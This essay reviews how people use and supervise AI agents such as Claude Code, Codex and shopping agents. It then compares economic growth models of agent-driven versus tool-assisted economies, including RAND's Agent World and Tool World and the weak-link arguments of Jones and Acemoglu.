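Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived. These figures are how long the agent worked, so they aren't comparable with METR's time horizons.

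By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to rely less on approving each action and more on watching the work and interrupting when they see a problem.

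Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude classified the actions and couldn't see whether someone reviewed the work later. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are usually easy to undo.

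### Who has moved from chatbots to agents?

OpenAI sells both a chatbot, ChatGPT, and an agent, Codex, so its records show how far customers have moved from one to the other. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of users in June 2026. They measured the share of each group that had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and Codex's share of the group's output tokens across the two products. They also checked how many Codex users ran two agents at once at any point in a week.

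| Group | Used Codex | Output from Codex | Codex users who never ran two agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% | 63.9% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% | 10.7% |

Agents account for a minority of business use in the second column and most of it in the third, because a few people use Codex very heavily and agents write a lot of text as they work. Among engineers at client organizations, Codex produced 88.3% of all output but only 26.8% of the average engineer's output. For legal staff the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. The number of users is the better guide to how many people find agents worthwhile. The two products also overlap, since 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an outside tool and about 40% of Codex turns didn't.

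Codex users are also requesting longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a small sample of individual accounts. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These figures count requests whether or not Codex completed them, and it may have failed at many.

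Many of the newest users are not programmers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through an organization rose 189-fold in ten months, presumably from a small base. But most companies have done little to adapt their work to agents. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, 19% of active users at the heaviest-using firms used "skills", which are reusable instructions for an agent, compared with 3% at typical firms.

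### Agents that shop and send email

Personal agents take more actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and extended them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Meta has a rival agent called Muse. In October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

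That is fast growth, but setting up an account takes little commitment. The number of users who let an agent spend money without asking would be a better measure of how much users value its autonomy.

### Do buyers want to supervise, or do they have to?

People may supervise agents because their involvement improves the result, or because the agents make too many mistakes to be left alone. If mistakes are the reason, people should step in less on a given kind of task as agents improve. If their involvement adds something beyond catching mistakes, they should stay involved even when the agent rarely fails. A manager who kept paying for checks that cost more than the errors they prevented would be paying for something else, such as having someone to hold accountable.

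The trends so far mostly suggest that mistakes are the reason. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help doubled between March and October 2026, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. All these figures come from AI companies, and researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

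The jump in OpenAI's internal use fits this explanation too. Willison (2026) notes that the median researcher's daily use stayed around $150 from June into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had just got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

Agents still make enough mistakes to justify a lot of supervision. In the six months to July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Kan and colleagues report a top score of 19.3% on GDPx, a benchmark of hard tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, although safety filters lowered some models' scores. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes how Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford, asked Claude Code to update a paper he had published five years earlier. The agent gathered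 new data and drafted a new paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to check the work by hand, who found a number of errors. Hall says no one ever updates such papers, so the agent was useful, but he couldn't have relied on the result without the check.

Supervising an agent involves stating preferences as well as catching errors. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to let the user choose between approaches (35%). People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). A better agent should need fewer corrections, but it may still have to ask which of two good designs the user prefers.

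Habit and company policy also matter. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available. Inside OpenAI, Codex's share of output in departments such as legal and recruiting rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026, during a company-wide push that included training. Lawyers at client organizations could use Codex too, but most hadn't started. Anthropic found that its longest turns lengthened steadily and didn't jump when a new model came out, and concluded that people give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle.

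People put more effort into higher-paid work, where delegating would save them the most. In chat and Cowork, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. People's judgement may be worth more in these tasks, or Claude may be less reliable, since Anthropic found that its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If people need fewer turns for the same high-paid tasks as Claude improves, they probably hadn't delegated more because Claude wasn't reliable enough.

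## How much faster could an economy grow with agents than with tools?

Today's sales are a poor guide to what agents could add to a whole economy over decades, so economists use growth models. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) describes forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Tobias Sytsma of the research organization RAND uses a model to compare agents with tools directly.

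### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) describes two hypothetical extremes. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can create more AI workers by buying more computers.

In both worlds, output depends on capital *K* (such as buildings and machines), technology *A* and labour *L*:

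*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

*L* is the number of human workers in Tool World, but in Agent World it also includes the agents, each of which does the work of one to ten people. If agents doubled *L*, output would rise by 57% immediately and reach twice its original level once capital had doubled too.

Technology improves through research, which produces new ideas each year in proportion to *R* × *A*^0.45, where *R* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. Because 0.45 is less than 1, the growth rate of technology falls as *A* rises, unless *R* keeps growing. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI researchers join the human ones, and each does as much research as 1 to 20 people.

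The number of agents is the stock of computing power multiplied by a conversion rate. Society invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in computing, which gets 15% cheaper each year. Starting in a year between 2026 and 2030, the conversion rate also rises as computing gets cheaper, which represents agents helping to make more agents.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain inputs at random:

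| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, or 2.6 at the median, and ends up about 3.6 times as large. A few extreme runs greatly raise the 3.6 figure. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 65% larger after 20 years.

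Tool World grows slightly faster in about 2% of runs. These runs have few agents, and the result may come from a quirk of the equations: AI tools help human researchers in Tool World but not in Agent World, although a real company with agents could use tools as well.

### How much of the gap did the model assume?

Sytsma says it is unsurprising that Agent World usually wins, because the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition. Tools also have a very limited role in the model. They make researchers more productive by an amount that stays the same throughout a run, so a tool in 2045 is no more helpful than one in 2025. They help other workers only indirectly, through the researchers' discoveries. Tool World's equations therefore omit the time saved if a chatbot lets the online shop's manager do a day's paperwork in an hour.

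That omission could matter a lot. If tools gradually made every worker 50% more productive over the 20 years, annual growth would rise by 1.3 to 2 percentage points, depending on how quickly capital caught up. That increase is at least half of the median gap.

The two worlds differ in how capable AI is as well as in whether it can act alone. Agent World has AI that matches people at everything, while Tool World has a collection of narrower systems. A fairer test of autonomy would give both worlds equally capable AI and require human approval in only one. Many real systems fit neither world. A driverless taxi replaces a driver, which isn't allowed in Tool World, but it can't do research or make copies of itself.

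Agent World also assumes that developers have made agents safe, that workers who lose their jobs find other useful things to do, and that nobody restricts the technology. Sytsma therefore presents the results as an upper bound, not a forecast.

### How many agents could the chips run?

The gap between the two worlds depends most on the conversion rate from computing power to agents. It also depends heavily on the share of output invested in computing and the productivity of AI researchers. Sytsma rates the evidence for the conversion rate as "highly speculative".

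The estimate starts from the human brain, which may do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A computer of that speed, running all day, could do the work of about four such brains working full-time hours. But the model's most optimistic rate is one agent for every 100 of these computers, which assumes that an agent needs about 400 times as much computing as a brain. Its least optimistic rate is one agent for every 100,000 computers. Sytsma attributes the wide range to uncertainty about how future AI will work.

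Recent estimates suggest that agents need much less computing power than the brain method assumes. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* calculates that the brain method would give OpenAI about 100,000 workers in 2025. Epoch AI instead estimated that GPT-5 was producing 19 trillion tokens a day and divided this by the number of tokens a person's daily work is worth. It estimated that number in two ways, from the speed of human thought and from the tokens GPT-5 needs for tasks that METR has timed people on. Together, these gave about 7 million workers, 70 times the brain-based figure, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

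A later, even larger estimate comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which uses forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate how many agents the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run. Stewart puts the number at 30 to 170 million at once for the best models. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

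Agents may also get cheaper faster than they do in the model. Under the model's most generous settings, the number of agents that a dollar of computing investment buys grows 1.38-fold each year, or about 660-fold over 20 years. The cost of AI performance has recently fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 660-fold improvement would take two and a half years, though the rate is unlikely to last for decades.

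So Sytsma may have underestimated how many agents there will be. But Epoch AI's Li and Bye count sessions of today's models, which fail at many jobs, whereas every agent in Sytsma's Agent World is at least as productive as an average worker. Sytsma acknowledges that current AI may fall short of that. Using a single conversion rate also ignores differences between tasks, which *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's own growth model, allows for.

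It is also unclear whether anyone will want so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing earned revenue at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. AI companies' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. Capacity growth has since sped up, reaching 4.6-fold in one year for agents' work according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li). Both a shortage and a glut of computing still seem possible.

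### What the remaining human work does to growth

Hundreds of millions of agents may still add little if people have to do part of every job. If AI does half of a job's hours at no cost and people must do the rest, each person can do at most twice as many jobs. If AI does 90% of the hours, output per person can rise tenfold. Branwen applied this rule to a single process, and here it applies to a whole economy.

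Checking lowers the limit. Here is what happens if checking AI's work takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do it:

| Share of hours AI takes over | Output per person, no checking | Output per person, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |

A supervised economy could therefore match Agent World's median advantage of 65% if AI took over about half of all working hours and investment kept pace. Matching the average advantage would require AI to take over about 90% of hours. With this much checking, output could never rise more than fivefold, so supervision reduces growth only a little at first but much more later.

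The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to take over far less than half. Sytsma cites his 2024 estimate that AI will add 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If AI takes over 5% of all work and cuts its cost by 30%, total costs fall by 1.5%, or about 0.15% a year over ten years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives two reasons for such caution: companies can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and most evidence of savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI. Acemoglu's estimate is close to the 0.2-point gain in Sytsma's Tool World, but this is weak confirmation because that gain comes entirely from research.

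Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, is more optimistic about AI itself but thinks "weak links" will delay the benefits. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though people still decide which matrix to invert. If software made up 2% of the economy, an unlimited free supply of it would make people only about 2% richer. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

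*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to American history. Within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. The benefit of giving a task to a machine therefore keeps growing, and Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, reports that automation accounts for about half of past growth. But the tasks left to people limit how much automating the others can raise output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that in Jones and Tonetti's model, AI raises output by just 4% by 2040, and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

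In the same model's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blog's author expects at least 30%, mainly because they expect automation to come sooner. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, finds that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. The two camps mainly disagree about how soon that will happen, and benchmarks and company records are better evidence on that than growth theory.

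The value of doing one task well can also depend on how well the others are done. Economists call models with this feature O-ring models, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, as *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains. Gans and Goldfarb's model of automation is one. Suppose a job has ten tasks, a person does each at 90% of perfect quality, and the value of the result is all ten qualities multiplied together. The result is then worth 35% of the best possible result. If AI does five of the tasks perfectly, this rises to 59%, and all of the remaining loss comes from the five human tasks.

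Improving one of those human tasks is now worth about 70% more than before, because less goes wrong in the other tasks. This is how partial automation can raise workers' incomes in Gans and Goldfarb's model. But an agent that could do the remaining human tasks well would also be worth more, so bottlenecks can strengthen the incentive to remove people from the process even while they slow growth.

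### Should agents do research or ordinary work?

In Sytsma's results, the extra growth seems to come mostly from research. When AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045, while a share below 25% makes little difference. Sytsma interprets this as a threshold, but measuring AI's role as a share exaggerates the threshold. Going from 10% to 50% raises the number of AI researchers per human researcher from one-ninth to one, while going from 50% to 90% raises it from one to nine. The runs with the most AI researchers also tend to have the most agents doing other work.

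Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that most of AI's economic value will come from broadly automating ordinary work. Research explains only part of past growth, and an AI that could do all of a researcher's job could probably do many other jobs.

According to Sytsma's equation, if the number of human researchers stays constant, doubling research effort would make technology about 17% better after 20 years than it would otherwise be. Researchers are only 0.5% of the workforce in the model, so doubling their effort would take very few agents. The same number of agents in ordinary jobs would raise output by only about 0.5%, so research looks like a much better use of agents while they are scarce.

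The comparison changes if people still have to do part of the work. If they have to do half the work of research, research effort can at most double and the gain is limited to 17%, whereas output per person doubles if AI does half the hours in ordinary work. If AI does 90% of the work, the gains are about threefold for research after 20 years and tenfold for ordinary work. So Erdil and Barnett are probably right that most of the value lies in ordinary work once agents are plentiful, provided agents can do similar shares of both kinds of work.

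Critics of that view reply that AI research is a special case, because it can improve the agents themselves. Epoch AI's article on digital workers raises this possibility. Seven million digital workers would be too few to transform a world economy with hundreds of times as many people, but the leading AI companies employ only about 10,000. If the digital workers could do those people's jobs, AI might improve much faster, which would allow more and better agents. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that some acceleration has begun. However, Stewart reports that leading models can't yet automate AI research, based on their results on InnovationEval, a new Epoch AI benchmark.

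History also gives reason for doubt. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth did not speed up. Ideas seem to have become harder to find. AI could add researchers far faster, but they would face the same problem, and their experiments would still take as long as before.

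### National growth and a company's profit

Companies buy agents for their own benefit, not to raise national growth. Epoch AI estimates that debugging that takes an engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 could be done by GPT-5 for $1 to $10. That saving is an incentive to use AI even if debugging is too small a part of the economy to change growth much. Likewise, the online shop's gain of $300 a month from choosing an agent over a forecasting model doesn't depend on GDP.

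Automation can be profitable for each company but bad for the economy. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas) describes how this might happen. If most people lose their incomes and the owners of AI already have everything they want, companies will sell less and cut production, even though they could produce more than ever. One company keeping its staff would not prevent this.

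Growth models can overstate a company's incentive too, especially for research. Suppose the shop's agent invents a way of packing parcels that saves $10,000 a year, and 99 similar shops copy it. The economy gains $1 million a year, but the shop that paid for the research gets only $10,000 of that and no longer has an advantage over its rivals.

When companies expect to profit from agents, their investment can raise growth before the agents have done any useful work. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. Companies had to pay for the chips and buildings whether or not revenue from agents would later cover the expense.

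Governments have more reason than companies to care about Sytsma's results, because they can tax the extra output and may fear falling behind other countries. Sytsma estimates that Tool World would be the better choice if its other benefits, such as safety, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, counting only the period to 2045. Sytsma also estimates that starting the rapid growth from agents a year earlier would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP, but this is too high because the calculation moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that has nothing to do with agents. The same method would show a gain of nearly a fifth of a year's GDP for an economy growing at 1.8% without AI.

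The model therefore shows why a government might hesitate to ban agents that work safely and can do everything people do. It is much weaker evidence about what a company will buy, because it leaves out the cost of an agent's mistakes and how much of the gain the buyer keeps.
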